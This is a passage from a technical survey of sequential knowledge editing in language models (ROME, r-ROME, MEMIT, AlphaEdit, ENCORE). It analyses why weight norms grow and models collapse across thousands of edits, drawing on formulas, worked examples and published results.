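Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli fixed the code in two ways. r-ROME uses the averaged key throughout, as the formula requires, and p-ROME uses the bare key throughout. C-ROME, from Yang and colleagues, makes the same fix as r-ROME.

With r-ROME, the largest updates to GPT-J shrank by orders of magnitude, and the model got through 5,000 sequential CounterFact edits without a sudden collapse:

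| Editor on GPT-J | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ROME, each edit on a fresh model | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 | 89.3 |
| r-ROME, each edit on a fresh model | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 | 92.2 |
| Original ROME, 5,000 in sequence | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| r-ROME, 5,000 in sequence | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 80.2 |
| p-ROME, 5,000 in sequence | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 | 75.6 |

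The 5,000 sequential r-ROME edits held, but they damaged many related facts. The neighbourhood score was 21 points lower than after single edits, and the model's average preference for the true answer on neighbourhood prompts fell from 26 percentage points to 0.16. These results don't support Gupta and colleagues' description of this as sequential editing without loss of performance.

Yang and colleagues tested C-ROME on the collapse facts. The highest perplexity after any of these edits to GPT-2 XL fell from about 26,000 to 71, compared with 69 for the unedited model, and the other two models were just as stable. But C-ROME failed to write most of the facts, because it attaches the new fact to a key that the model does not produce when the subject comes first. In the numerical example, using the averaged key throughout changes the output for the bare key by only 0.02 instead of 5.

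Yang and colleagues therefore put one of the random texts used during editing in front of the test prompt as well. Efficacy recovered almost completely, but generalization improved much less:

| Model, collapse facts only | Efficacy, bare prompt | Efficacy, with prefix | Generalization, bare prompt | Generalization, with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5.2% | 100% | 14.3% | 16.9% |
| GPT-J | 30.6% | 100% | 30.8% | 32.9% |
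| Llama-2-7B | 18.7% | 91.3% | 12.7% | 29.4% |

On the rest of CounterFact, C-ROME's generalization was between 42% and 50%. The repair thus makes these facts safe to edit, but the model gives the new answer reliably only if the user adds text before the question, and it often fails to give it when the question is reworded.

### Growth that remains after the repair

The repair comes close to a controlled experiment on update size. The faulty and repaired updates share the row vector $C^{-1}\bar k$. Their column vectors can differ because the two keys produce different outputs, but most of the difference in size comes from the denominator. The faulty update destroys the model and the repaired one leaves it working, which is good evidence that a single update can cause collapse by being too large. It is much weaker evidence that a norm that doubles over thousands of edits causes collapse. The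 experiment also cannot separate the effect of the norm from that of the changed outputs for ordinary keys.

Older ROME results mix sudden and gradual damage. In the MEMIT paper, GPT-J scored near 50 after 10,000 ROME edits, but at the rate Yang and colleagues found, about 39 of those edits would each be enough to disable the model. The score is therefore weak evidence about slow norm growth, and a coding error explains part of the gap between ROME and MEMIT in such comparisons.

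Recent results can have the same problem. The maintainers of EasyEdit, a widely used library of editors, agreed to add r-ROME in the discussion *Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*, but the library also kept the original. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) used the library's ordinary ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that it placed China in Antarctica, with "China" as the first word of the prompt. The model's perplexity rose fiftyfold, and the denominator and the update norm were both off by three orders of magnitude. With r-ROME, all three measures returned to normal. Even the original code did no such harm when the edit was to Sri Lanka, which is more than one token, or to Germany in the middle of a prompt. Results reported for "ROME" may therefore still be affected by the fault unless the study names the corrected version.

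The norm keeps growing slowly even without the jumps. Gupta and colleagues found that the size of the weight change rose smoothly under r-ROME, and they list the continuing loss of general ability as a limitation. Hu and colleagues used the original ROME but removed the facts that caused jumps. The norm rose far less, but it still climbed steadily, and the model's performance declined with it.

The fault in ROME does not explain every rapid collapse. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Yang and colleagues combined the collapse facts of all three models into a set of 107 and applied them in sequence with MEMIT. GPT-J and Llama-2-7B collapsed in fewer than 60 edits, although both stayed stable through 107 ordinary facts. MEMIT's formula does not divide by the product of two different keys, so these facts must also be difficult for some other reason. In the norm-anchor paper, Liu and colleagues propose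 that the gradual growth in weights comes from a feedback loop in which larger weights lead to longer target values, which enlarge the weights further.

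## Mathematical accounts of why the norm grows

The norm-anchor paper bases its proposed feedback loop on an exact formula for how one edit changes the norm. Other researchers have derived upper bounds on the norm, or have traced the damage to overlapping keys without referring to the norm. Each account depends on what happens to the target values as edits accumulate, so they disagree less than they seem to.

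### The effect of one edit

Liu and colleagues begin with a single ROME-style edit and set the matrix $C$ to the identity. With $v_{\text{old}} = Wk$ for the current output and $r = v_* - v_{\text{old}}$ for the residual, the update is $\Delta = r k^{\top}/\|k\|^2$. The squared norm of the new matrix is $\|W\|_F^2 + 2\langle W,\Delta\rangle + \|\Delta\|_F^2$, and for this update

$$\|\Delta\|_F^2 = \frac{\|r\|^2}{\|k\|^2}, \qquad \langle W,\Delta\rangle = \frac{r^{\top}v_{\text{old}}}{\|k\|^2} .$$

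Because $v_* = v_{\text{old}} + r$, the squared length of the target value is $\|v_{\text{old}}\|^2 + 2r^{\top}v_{\text{old}} + \|r\|^2$. The terms therefore combine into

$$\|W_n\|_F^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|_F^2 + \frac{\|v_*\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2} .$$

Geometrically, a matrix's squared norm is the sum of the squared lengths of its outputs for any full set of perpendicular inputs of length one. We can choose the set so that one input points along $k$. The edit changes only the output for that input, so the norm rises if the new output is longer than the old one and falls if it is shorter.

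Take the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), whose norm is 5, and the key (1, 1). The current output is (3, 6), with squared length 45, and the squared length of the key is 2. Three possible target values give:

| Target value | Squared length | Change in squared norm | New norm | Norm of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 7) | 74 | +14.5 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| (3, 4) | 25 | −10 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| (6, 3) | 45 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

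The edit with the target (6, 3) makes the largest change to the matrix but leaves the norm at 5, because it turns the output without lengthening it.

In practice most edits should raise the norm. If the residual points in no consistent direction relative to the old output, $r^{\top}v_{\text{old}}$ averages out to zero and an edit adds $\|r\|^2/\|k\|^2$ to the squared norm on average. If these additions are equal in size, the norm itself grows only with the square root of the number of edits, so this effect alone cannot produce exponential growth.

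### The feedback loop

The extra ingredient is that target values get longer as the matrix grows. Liu and colleagues stopped at several checkpoints during a run of edits, averaged the squared lengths of the old and target values over a sample of facts, and plotted them against the squared norm of the matrix. Both sets of points lay close to straight lines:

$$\mathbb{E}\|v_*\|^2 \approx s_{\text{new}}\|W\|_F^2 + b_{\text{new}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\|v_{\text{old}}\|^2 \approx s_{\text{old}}\|W\|_F^2 + b_{\text{old}} ,$$

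with $s_{\text{new}}$ larger than $s_{\text{old}}$. Key lengths hardly changed, so they replaced $1/\|k\|^2$ with its average, $\kappa$. Putting these into the formula for one edit gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|W_n\|_F^2 \approx R\,\mathbb{E}\|W_{n-1}\|_F^2 + (R-1)\,a, \qquad R = 1 + \kappa\,(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}),$$

where $a = (b_{\text{new}}-b_{\text{old}})/(s_{\text{new}}-s_{\text{old}})$. Each edit multiplies the squared norm plus $a$ by $R$, so after $n$ edits the squared norm is about $R^n\|W_0\|_F^2 + a(R^n-1)$.

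The norm can grow substantially even when $R$ is barely above one. If $a$ is zero and $R$ is 1.002, the norm grows about 2.7-fold in 1,000 edits (7.4-fold when squared) and 7.4-fold in 2,000 (54-fold when squared). MEMIT's growth in the *Lifelong* paper corresponds to an $R$ of at least 1.047 per update, although the single-edit formula applies only loosely to batches of 100 facts.

Old values lengthen because they are outputs of the growing matrix. The loop also requires the correction $r$ to lengthen. Two mechanisms make this likely, although the fits test neither. First, MEMIT limits the correction to a fraction of the hidden vector's length, so a longer hidden vector permits a longer correction. Second, later blocks rescale the hidden vector to a standard size before using it, so a correction of fixed length has less effect on a longer vector. The search for a target value then needs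 a longer correction to make the new answer likely.

An editor that instead gave every target value the same length $\tau$ would break the loop. As the matrix's norm grew, its old values would lengthen until they were as long as the targets on average. Edits would then lower the norm as often as they raised it. Based on the fitted lines, this balance would occur at a squared norm of $(\tau^2 - b_{\text{old}})/s_{\text{old}}$.

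Liu and colleagues describe exponential growth as formally proved, but only the formula for one edit is exact. The exponential growth depends on the fitted lines, particularly on $s_{\text{new}}$ exceeding $s_{\text{old}}$. The fits also cannot separate the effect of a larger matrix from damage done by earlier edits, because both increase during a run. One could test the effect of matrix size alone by scaling up the matrix of an unedited model and measuring how long its target values become.

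### What changes with real key statistics

Setting $C$ to the identity treats all input directions alike. With the $C$ that ROME and MEMIT actually use, the update points along $C^{-1}k$ instead of $k$, and the term $\langle W,\Delta\rangle$ no longer reduces to the old output. Liu and colleagues show that the formula still holds for a weighted version of the matrix:

$$\|W_nC^{1/2}\|_F^2 = \|W_{n-1}C^{1/2}\|_F^2 + \frac{\|v_*\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k} .$$

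Here $C^{1/2}$ is the matrix whose square is $C$. When they repeated the measurements with weighted norms and keys, key lengths were again steady and the points again lay close to straight lines.

Since $C$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over ordinary keys, the squared weighted norm $\|WC^{1/2}\|_F^2$ is the average squared length of the matrix's outputs for those keys. With a realistic $C$, the recursion therefore describes how much the block's output grows on ordinary text. The plain norm can rise while the weighted norm barely moves, but if the weighted norm grows exponentially for long enough, the plain norm must too, because $C$ gives every direction a finite weight.

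### Upper limits on the norm

In *Rethinking*, Liu and colleagues ask how large the norm could possibly become. They assume that no key is longer than a constant $c_k$ and no residual longer than a constant $c_r$. They also assume that keys cover every direction, so that the average squared component of a key along any direction is at least $\alpha$. Under these assumptions, the norm can exceed its original value by at most the following amounts after $t$ edits:

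| Version of the editor | Most that edit number $s$ can add | Most that $t$ edits can add |
|---|---|---|
| History-agnostic | $c_r/(2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}})$ | $t\,c_r/(2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}})$ |
| History-regularized | $c_rc_k/(\alpha s)$ | $(c_rc_k/\alpha)(1+\log t)$ |
| Batch-equivalent | no separate limit | $c_rc_k/\alpha$ |

The number $\lambda_{\min}$ measures how strongly the keys of the model's original knowledge cover the direction they cover least. A history-agnostic editor has the same limit on the size of each update, so the total can grow linearly with the number of edits. A history-regularized editor divides by a matrix that includes the keys of all earlier edits. This matrix grows with every edit, which shrinks the limit to a half, a third, a quarter and so on, so the total can grow only roughly logarithmically. In the batch-equivalent version, the summed residuals and the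 matrix that divides them both grow in proportion to $t$, so their growth cancels.

Liu and colleagues show that such growth can really occur with a "matrix" that is a single number. Every key is 1, every residual is 1, and the original knowledge counts as one further key. The history-agnostic editor adds 1/2 at every edit. The history-regularized editor adds 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4. The batch-equivalent editor has added $t/(t+1)$ in total after $t$ edits:

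| Edits | History-agnostic | History-regularized | Batch-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 6.5 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.8 | 0.9999 |

These limits are worst cases in which every update pushes the weights in the same direction. Real updates partly cancel, so the limits do not predict the actual growth. The assumption that the edits cover every direction also fails early in a run. Keys in Llama-3-8B have 14,336 entries, so 10,000 single-fact edits cannot cover every direction. In the directions they miss, only the term that preserves the original knowledge restrains the updates.

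The measurements partly fit the limits. In Qwen3-8B edited with the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT, the norm of layer 4 rose by 7 between 1,000 and 2,000 CounterFact edits but by only 3 between 9,000 and 10,000, as expected near a ceiling. With zsRE facts, growth slowed much less, and the norm rose by 3 to 5 per thousand edits throughout. Logarithmic growth cannot explain the jump in the norm near 6,000 edits under history-regularized MEMIT. Because $1+\log t$ rises by only about 2% between 5,000 and 6,000 edits, the quantities assumed to be constant must have grown.

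### Moving targets

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Labyrinth and the Thread* that AlphaEdit's sequential updates add up exactly to the single update that would write all the facts at once. The same holds for MEMIT if its formula includes the keys of all earlier edits. The updates add up this way because the editor measures each residual against the current weights, which subtracts what earlier edits already contributed to the output for that key. By this result, a history-regularized editor is equivalent to a batch editor and should have the constant limit, which seems to contradict the gap between the logarithmic and constant limits.

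The difference lies in the target values, although Wang and colleagues' proof uses the same list of targets for both procedures. In *Rethinking*, the batch-equivalent editor finds its keys and residuals by running the original model, whereas an ordinary history-regularized editor searches for each target in the model as edited so far. The assumed bound on residuals keeps each target close to the current output, but that output can keep moving.

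In the history-regularized case of the one-number example, a residual of 1 means that every target lies 1 above the current weight. If the weight starts at zero, the target for the 10,000th edit is 9.8. If all 10,000 edits had a target of 1 instead, the same editor would end at 10,000/10,001, exactly like the batch-equivalent one. Even the history-agnostic editor would settle at 1. The unlimited growth in this example thus comes from targets that move with the weights, which also cause the feedback loop.

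The two papers by Liu and colleagues still differ on the rate of growth, linear at most in one and exponential in the other. The reason is what each assumes about residuals. With $C$ set to the identity, an update has norm $\|r\|/\|k\|$, so

$$\|W_n\|_F \le \|W_{n-1}\|_F + \|r_n\|/\|k_n\| .$$

If residuals stay below a fixed length and key lengths are steady, each edit adds at most a fixed amount to the norm, so growth is at most linear. If residuals lengthen in proportion to the norm, each edit can increase the norm by a fixed percentage, so growth can be exponential. At 0.1% per edit, the norm grows to 2.7 times its original size in 1,000 edits, the same as with an $R$ of 1.002.

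The straight lines in the norm-anchor paper imply that residuals grow with the weight norm, because they show the gap between the squared lengths of target and old values growing with the squared norm. If residuals were bounded, the gap would grow only with the norm. *Rethinking* acknowledges that its constants can scale with the weights near collapse, so the two accounts are consistent for that phase. They differ on the long period before it, when the model still works. Plotting the average residual length against the number of edits would show which assumption holds during that period.

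### Interference between overlapping keys

None of this explains why a model with a larger matrix should stop working. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, start from the damage instead. They add up the shifts that a whole run of ROME edits causes in the outputs for overlapping keys. After $n$ edits, the output for some other key $k_j$ has changed by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_i,k_j)\,r_i, \qquad p(k_i,k_j) = \frac{k_i^{\top}C^{-1}k_j}{k_i^{\top}C^{-1}k_i} .$$

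The coefficient $p$ is the overlap from the ROME formula. It is 1 for identical keys and 0 for keys orthogonal under $C^{-1}$. If $p$ were 0 for every pair of different facts, an editor could change any fact without disturbing another. For a fact written during the run, the sum includes only later edits, so the oldest edits accumulate the most interference.

Some overlap between keys is unavoidable if a model stores more facts than its keys have dimensions. A three-dimensional space, for instance, has room for only three mutually perpendicular directions. A network can still represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which researchers call superposition.

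Hu and colleagues measured the overlap among 128 CounterFact facts in eleven models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. Different facts overlapped in every layer of every model. Most overlap coefficients were close to zero, as was their mean, but a few were large. Within a family, larger models had less overlap, and later layers had more than earlier ones.

Hu and colleagues' most striking examples are weaker evidence than they appear. In GPT-J's first layer, the coefficient is 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, so an edit that made French the native language of one would do the same to the other. They attribute such cases to closely related knowledge, but spelling probably explains the perfect scores better than meaning. GPT-J's first feed-forward block receives only the current token's vector, before attention has added any context,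 so two subjects that end in the same token have the same key there. The coefficient is also 1.00 for "Mac OS X 10.1" and "Windows 8.1", and 0.13 for "Windows 2000" and "Honda S2000". In addition, editing methods normally change GPT-J's layers 3 to 8, where keys carry more context.

Hu and colleagues conclude that interference accumulates linearly without limit, but this holds only if the shifts keep pointing the same way. Suppose 10,000 edits each have a residual of length 1 and an overlap of 0.01 with some other fact. If all the shifts point in one direction, they add up to a change of length 100. If the directions are random, they mostly cancel, leaving a change of about 1. The finding that coefficients average to zero suggests a good deal of cancellation.

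The updates don't cancel out if they share a direction. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) splits the overlap between two gradient-based updates into a part from their individual gradients and a part from an average direction common to all edits. The common part pushes the weights the same way regardless of which facts are edited. Even a small common part can dominate the drift. For 1,000 updates of norm 1, an inner product of 0.01 between every pair raises the drift from 32 to 105.

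Interference can also build up in AlphaEdit because its projection is only approximate. Its formula omits a term that would be zero if the projection were exact, and Wang and colleagues show that this term grows with the sum of all updates so far. When they edited Llama-3 with a version of AlphaEdit that also ignored earlier edits, the model's score on the sentiment test SST fell from 0.831 to zero. The score was 0.846 when they restored the omitted term, which pulls the outputs for ordinary keys back towards their original values. This result links the collapse to accumulated changes in outputs, but the restored term also limits how far the weights can move, so growth in the norm could still have contributed.

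Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, also attribute failure to accumulated noise. They relate this noise to edits that activate irrelevant knowledge and to conflicts between pieces of knowledge activated together.

Hu and colleagues' own test of the idea is less informative. They edited GPT-J with ROME, and its confidence in unrelated facts fell until it could no longer recall them. Interference would have this effect, but so would a growing norm. If they used the original ROME code, a single disabling edit could also have caused the final loss.

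### Where the predictions differ

The superposition and feedback-loop accounts are compatible, because the loop needs overlapping keys. If all keys were perpendicular, earlier edits would not change the output for a new key. The search would then find the same target value as in the original model, so target values would not lengthen. When keys overlap, one edit can lengthen the target values of later edits, and the longer residuals increase the interference because each residual appears in the sum that gives the damage.

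The accounts still make different predictions. If the feedback loop drives the growth, an editor that holds the length of its target values fixed should stop it, even if the keys overlap as much as before. *Rethinking* links growth to how earlier edits are treated. If so, protecting the keys of those edits should slow the growth, and taking all target values from the original model should remove the gap between editing one fact at a time and editing them all at once.

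On the superposition account, a model can suffer damage while its norm stays constant. In the first example, the edit with the target (6, 3) leaves the norm at 5 but changes the output for the key (1, 0) from (1, 2) to (2.5, 0.5). The damage should be worst for facts whose keys overlap most with the edited keys and, among edited facts, for the oldest. Larger models in the same family should also last longer. GPT-2 XL outlasted the larger GPT-J under MEMIT, but they are from different families, so comparing them doesn't fairly test this prediction.

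Fixing the length of the target values would help to distinguish whether norm growth or interference causes the collapse, because it should stop the norm from growing without removing the overlap between keys. If growth is the cause, the model should then keep working. If interference is the cause, the model should still lose unrelated facts, though more slowly, because the residuals would no longer lengthen.

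## Measurements of activations inside the edited model

The usual explanation of how norm growth could disable a model is that the edited blocks produce longer output vectors, which outweigh those of the other blocks. Several groups have looked for this effect by measuring activations, the vectors a model computes as it processes text.

### How one block can dominate the sum

Written out in full, the residual stream after the last of $L$ layers is

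$$h^L = h^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} a^l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m^l ,$$

where $h^0$ is the token's starting vector. If one term grows longer while the others stay the same, the sum turns towards that term. In the *Lifelong* paper, Gupta and colleagues prove that the angle between the two approaches zero as the term grows.

Two perpendicular vectors of length one, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are enough to show the effect:

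| | Sum | Angle between sum and first vector | First vector's share of total length | Size of second vector after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at length one | (1, 1) | 45° | 50% | 0.71 |
| First vector ten times longer | (10, 1) | 5.7° | 91% | 0.10 |

The last column shows the effect of normalization, in which later blocks rescale the running sum (here to length one). The second vector has not changed, but later blocks now receive it at about a seventh of its former strength. Normalization shrinks all parts of the sum by the same factor, so it cannot restore the balance among them.

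On this explanation, growth does harm only when some matrices outgrow the rest. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (Gupta, Fang and colleagues, 2025) offers some support from ordinary training. The weight norms of Llama-2-7B also rose when it was trained further on 20 billion tokens of Python code, and when it was fine-tuned on 110,000 programming questions, but this growth did not harm the model. Gupta, Fang and colleagues believe this is because all the matrices grew together. The comparison is loose, since ordinary training also keeps adjusting the matrices to one another and editing does not.

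### The edited layers' share of the output

To measure the imbalance, Gupta and colleagues had Llama-3-8B predict one word for each of 30,000 Wikipedia examples, before editing and after the 10,000 edits of the *Lifelong* study. They divided the length of each block's output by the summed lengths of all the outputs, as in the fourth column of the table above.

Layer 8's feed-forward block accounted for about 1% of the total before editing. Its share rose to 7% with AlphaEdit and to almost 40% with MEMIT. The combined share of all the layers that MEMIT edits reached 85%, up from less than 4% before editing, according to the published version of the study, *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (Gupta, Preteepamornkul and colleagues, 2025). The edited blocks supply five of the 65 terms in this model's final sum (the paper counts four).

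These shares grew much faster than the weight norms. For the edited layers to go from under 4% to 85%, their outputs must have lengthened more than a hundredfold relative to everything else. Gupta and colleagues describe the weight norms as growing to more than ten times their original size. Either the growth was concentrated in directions that ordinary keys share, or the other blocks' outputs shrank.

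The AlphaEdit figure is more surprising, because AlphaEdit's projection is supposed to leave the outputs for Wikipedia keys unchanged. On Wikipedia text, layer 8's share still rose sevenfold, while the weight norms only doubled. One possible reason is that edits to layers 4 to 7 change the keys that reach layer 8, so those keys no longer lie in the directions that layer 8's projection protects.

Gupta and colleagues took these measurements once, at the end of the run. The MEMIT-edited model had already collapsed by then, so the 85% figure doesn't establish whether the imbalance came before the damage.

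### "Importance hacking"

Gupta and colleagues also use the shares to explain why edits succeed. In the first version of the paper, they call norm growth a hidden shortcut. The edited layers produce longer outputs, so they have more influence over the final vector and can override the rest of the model's contributions. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking". The same override would damage general ability, because that depends on the other blocks.

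The part of this claim about edit success has little support. Under MEMIT, the edited layers had their largest share in a model whose efficacy had fallen to chance, so extra influence on that scale clearly does not keep edits working. Edits also don't seem to need the extra influence, since single edits to a fresh model nearly always succeed, and an editor that limits norm growth can write thousands of facts while keeping the shares close to their original values. Somewhat larger output norms could still help new edits succeed in a model that earlier edits have already disturbed. The published paper drops the term from its main text and says only that the larger influence "possibly" helps.

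The other half, that dominance destroys general ability, is more plausible, but a share of the total length is a poor measure of influence because it ignores direction. After MEMIT's edits, layer 8 accounted for almost 40% of the total length and the other edited layers for about 45%. If those other layers' outputs pointed directly against layer 8's, the edited layers would nearly cancel and contribute less to the sum than the remaining blocks do. That much cancellation is unlikely, but we can't determine the actual amount from the shares. Projecting each output onto the final sum would measure influence better, because the projections account for direction and add up exactly to the sum's length.

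A block can dominate the sum without determining the answer. For example, it may add the same long vector for every prompt, in a direction that has no effect on the choice of the next word. That vector does harm only through normalization, by shrinking everything else in the sum. A short vector that points towards one particular word can affect the answer more.

### Changes in the layers after the edit

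Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through GPT-2 XL before editing and after 100, 500 and 2,000 ROME edits to layer 17. The residual stream kept its original length up to that layer. Beyond it, the stream became shorter as edits accumulated, and after 2,000 edits its length at layer 40 was only about half the original. If a longer output simply overwhelmed the sum, the stream should have become longer.

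Their explanation, which draws on the *Lifelong* study, is that the edited layer's share rises because its output grows while the outputs of later layers shrink. Later layers learned to respond to particular kinds of input, and they may add less when their input no longer resembles what they saw in training. If so, part of the rise in share is a result of the model's failure rather than a cause of it.

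Gupta and colleagues tested whether the vectors had also changed direction by using simple classifiers trained on the unedited model. Each was trained to distinguish residual-stream vectors from two given layers, and nearly all were almost perfectly accurate. On the edited model, their accuracy began to fall immediately after the edited layer. After 2,000 edits, the classifiers often assigned vectors to the wrong layer.

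Gupta and colleagues correctly conclude that the vectors now occupy a different region of the space, but the test does not separate changes in direction from changes in length. A linear classifier responds to both, so some vectors may have been misclassified only because they had become shorter. If these runs used the original ROME code, a few disabling edits could also account for much of the change.

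A comparison in the norm-anchor paper has a similar limitation. Liu and colleagues recorded the edited module's activations on 1,000 factual prompts that were not among the edits, in the unedited model and after 100 and 500 edits. They measured the shift as the distance between the average activations before and after editing. To show the spread, they projected the activations onto the two directions in which the unedited model's activations varied most.

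The average activation had moved substantially from its original position, and the activations had spread out. Both changes were much larger after 500 edits than after 100. When the editor held its target values to a fixed length, the activations stayed close to their original values.

Liu and colleagues infer that later layers receive inputs unlike any in training, and that this causes many kinds of failure. But scaling up every activation by the same factor would also shift the average and widen the spread without changing the activations' directions, and normalization would remove much of that change before the next block. The timing is also only partly informative, because MEMIT had collapsed Llama-3-8B by 400 edits in the same paper, so only a measurement at 100 edits could give an early warning for that model.

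The paper also suggests that large activations could saturate attention, so that a token attends almost entirely to one other token. In GPT-2 and Llama models, a longer activation vector cannot cause this by itself, because these models normalize the vector before each attention block. The edits would also have to change the vector's direction.

### Equal changes in norm, unequal damage

In an experiment by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, direction mattered at least as much as size. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a number called a singular value, and outputs the result along another direction. The parts with the largest singular values affect the matrix's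 outputs most.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the singular components of Llama-3-8B's feed-forward matrices by singular value and divided them into ten groups with equal sums of singular values. They then added random changes of equal Frobenius norm, each acting on the input directions of one group. Changes to the top two groups sharply reduced the model's GLUE scores, while changes to the bottom three had little or no effect. The size of a weight change is therefore not enough to predict the damage. A likely reason is that ordinary keys point more strongly along the leading directions.

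They also followed the leading directions through 2,000 CounterFact edits, made with MEMIT in 20 batches of 100. Edit success and GLUE scores held up at first, fell rapidly after the tenth batch and had almost completely collapsed by the twentieth. By then, the leading directions of the edited matrix were nearly perpendicular to the original ones.

This looks like evidence for a change of direction rather than growth, but the two are hard to separate here. If the edits add components with larger singular values than the original ones, the new components become the leading ones. The original directions can still be present below them, much as a block's output remains in a sum that another block dominates. The timing doesn't show the cause either, because the overall similarity between the leading components of the two matrices dropped sharply only after about the fifteenth batch, when the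 scores were already falling.

If an edit changes only the direction of an output, as in the earlier example with the target (6, 3), the block's share of the total length stays the same, so measurements of shares would miss the damage. Real edits usually change both length and direction. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* derives interference similar to that in the example for least-squares edits in general, and adds that the usual tests of single edits can fail to detect it.

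### The missing rescaling test

One could test the imbalance explanation directly by scaling each edited matrix in a collapsed model back to its original norm and seeing whether the model recovers. No published study appears to have done this. Liu and colleagues rescale the target value vectors before each edit, which prevents growth instead of reversing it.

If the model recovered after rescaling, this would be strong evidence that the imbalance had disabled it, because rescaling doesn't correct changed directions. A failure to recover would be less informative, since rescaling also shrinks what remains of the original matrix. For example, if changes orthogonal to the original matrix increased its norm tenfold, dividing the edited matrix by ten would restore the norm but leave the original part at a tenth of its strength. The rescaled matrix would still differ from the original by 134% of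 the original norm.

Restoring the norm might not restore the balance. If the edited layers account for 85% of the total output length and their outputs become ten times shorter, their share falls to about 36%, still far above the original 4%.

A cleaner experiment would run the edited and unedited models side by side and change the edited blocks' outputs directly. One version would restore each output's original length but keep its new direction, and the other would restore the original direction but keep the new length. If only restoring the length prevented collapse, the excess length would be the cause. If only restoring the direction did, the cause would be the changed directions. If the model collapsed in both versions, either change alone would be enough to cause collapse.

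## Experiments that restrict the change to the weights

In the norm-anchor paper, Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation between collapse and explosive norm growth. A more direct test of whether norm growth causes collapse is to limit how much the weights change during editing and check whether the model still collapses. Several editing methods limit this change, mostly by restricting how much each update can alter the matrix. This restriction reduces both norm growth and the disturbance to other outputs, so when it prevents collapse, either effect could be the reason.

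### The penalty in ENCORE

ENCORE, the editor that Gupta and colleagues introduce in the *Lifelong* paper, makes two changes to MEMIT. It adds a penalty to the formula for the weight update, and it ends the search for each target value earlier. The penalty is a third term in MEMIT's objective:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_k\|\hat Wk - W_0k\|^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{B}\|\hat Wk_i - v_i\|^2 + \lambda_n\|\hat W - W_0\|_F^2 .$$

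The problem is still one of least squares, so it keeps an exact solution:

$$\Delta = RK^{\top}(\lambda C + KK^{\top} + \lambda_n I)^{-1} .$$

The only difference from MEMIT's formula is the term $\lambda_n I$, which adds $\lambda_n$ to every diagonal entry of the matrix that the formula inverts.

As written, ENCORE limits the size of each update but not the total distance from the unedited weights. Gupta and colleagues call $W_0$ the original weight matrix, which suggests the unedited one, but in a sequence of edits it must be the matrix left by the last update. The formula sets the new matrix to $W_0 + \Delta$, so if $W_0$ were always the unedited matrix, each batch would erase the batches before it. A penalty on distance from the unedited matrix would also change $RK^{\top}$ in the solution to $RK^{\top} - \lambda_n D$, where $D$ is the drift so far, and the published formula has no such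 term.

The one-number example from the section on mathematics, where every key and residual is 1, shows how much this can matter. If the starting weight is 0 and the penalty's strength is 1, the results are:

| Editor | Change at each edit | Weight after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1/2 | 500 |
| Penalty on each step | 1/3 | 333 |
| Penalty on distance from the original | (1 − current weight)/3 | 1 |

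Penalizing the size of each update slows the growth in weight norm but doesn't stop it. The growth stops if the penalty is instead on the weights' distance from their original values, but each update then also weakens the earlier edits a little.

The penalty acts mainly in directions where ordinary keys have small components, because MEMIT's preservation term already resists change along each direction in proportion to the average squared component of ordinary keys. For Llama-3-8B, Gupta and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 15,000 and $\lambda_n$ to 20, so the penalty exceeds the preservation term only where that average is below about 0.0013. The penalty therefore adds little direct protection for outputs on ordinary text. It may protect them indirectly, because edits to one layer change the keys that reach the next, and the changed keys may point in directions in which ordinary keys did not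 point before.

### Early stopping and over-confident edits

The other change is to end the search for the target value earlier. MEMIT normally searches for a fixed number of steps or until the error falls below a threshold. By then, the model gives the new answer an average probability of 95% to 100%. Gupta and colleagues stop once the new answer is the most probable next token after every random prefix, which they call most-probable early stopping. ENCORE runs one to four steps beyond that point, depending on the model and the dataset.

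One experiment, meant to show that standard edits are over-confident, made 1,000 single-fact CounterFact edits with each editor and compared the probability of the new answers with the probability that the unedited model gives to facts it already knows. For Llama-3-8B, the unedited model's probability for known facts is 0.49.

| Editor, Llama-3-8B | Probability, standard search | Probability, early stopping | Seconds per edit, standard | Seconds per edit, early stopping |
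|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMET | 0.99 | 0.61 | 7.65 | 1.86 |
| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.41 | 8.71 | 3.31 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.75 | 0.33 | 9.44 | 3.43 |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit meet the target values only approximately, so edited facts end up with a lower probability than the search for those values reached. With early stopping, this shortfall can make edited facts less probable than facts the model knew before editing. On GPT-2 XL, the probability of MEMIT's edits fell to 0.14, compared with 0.39 for facts the unedited model knew.

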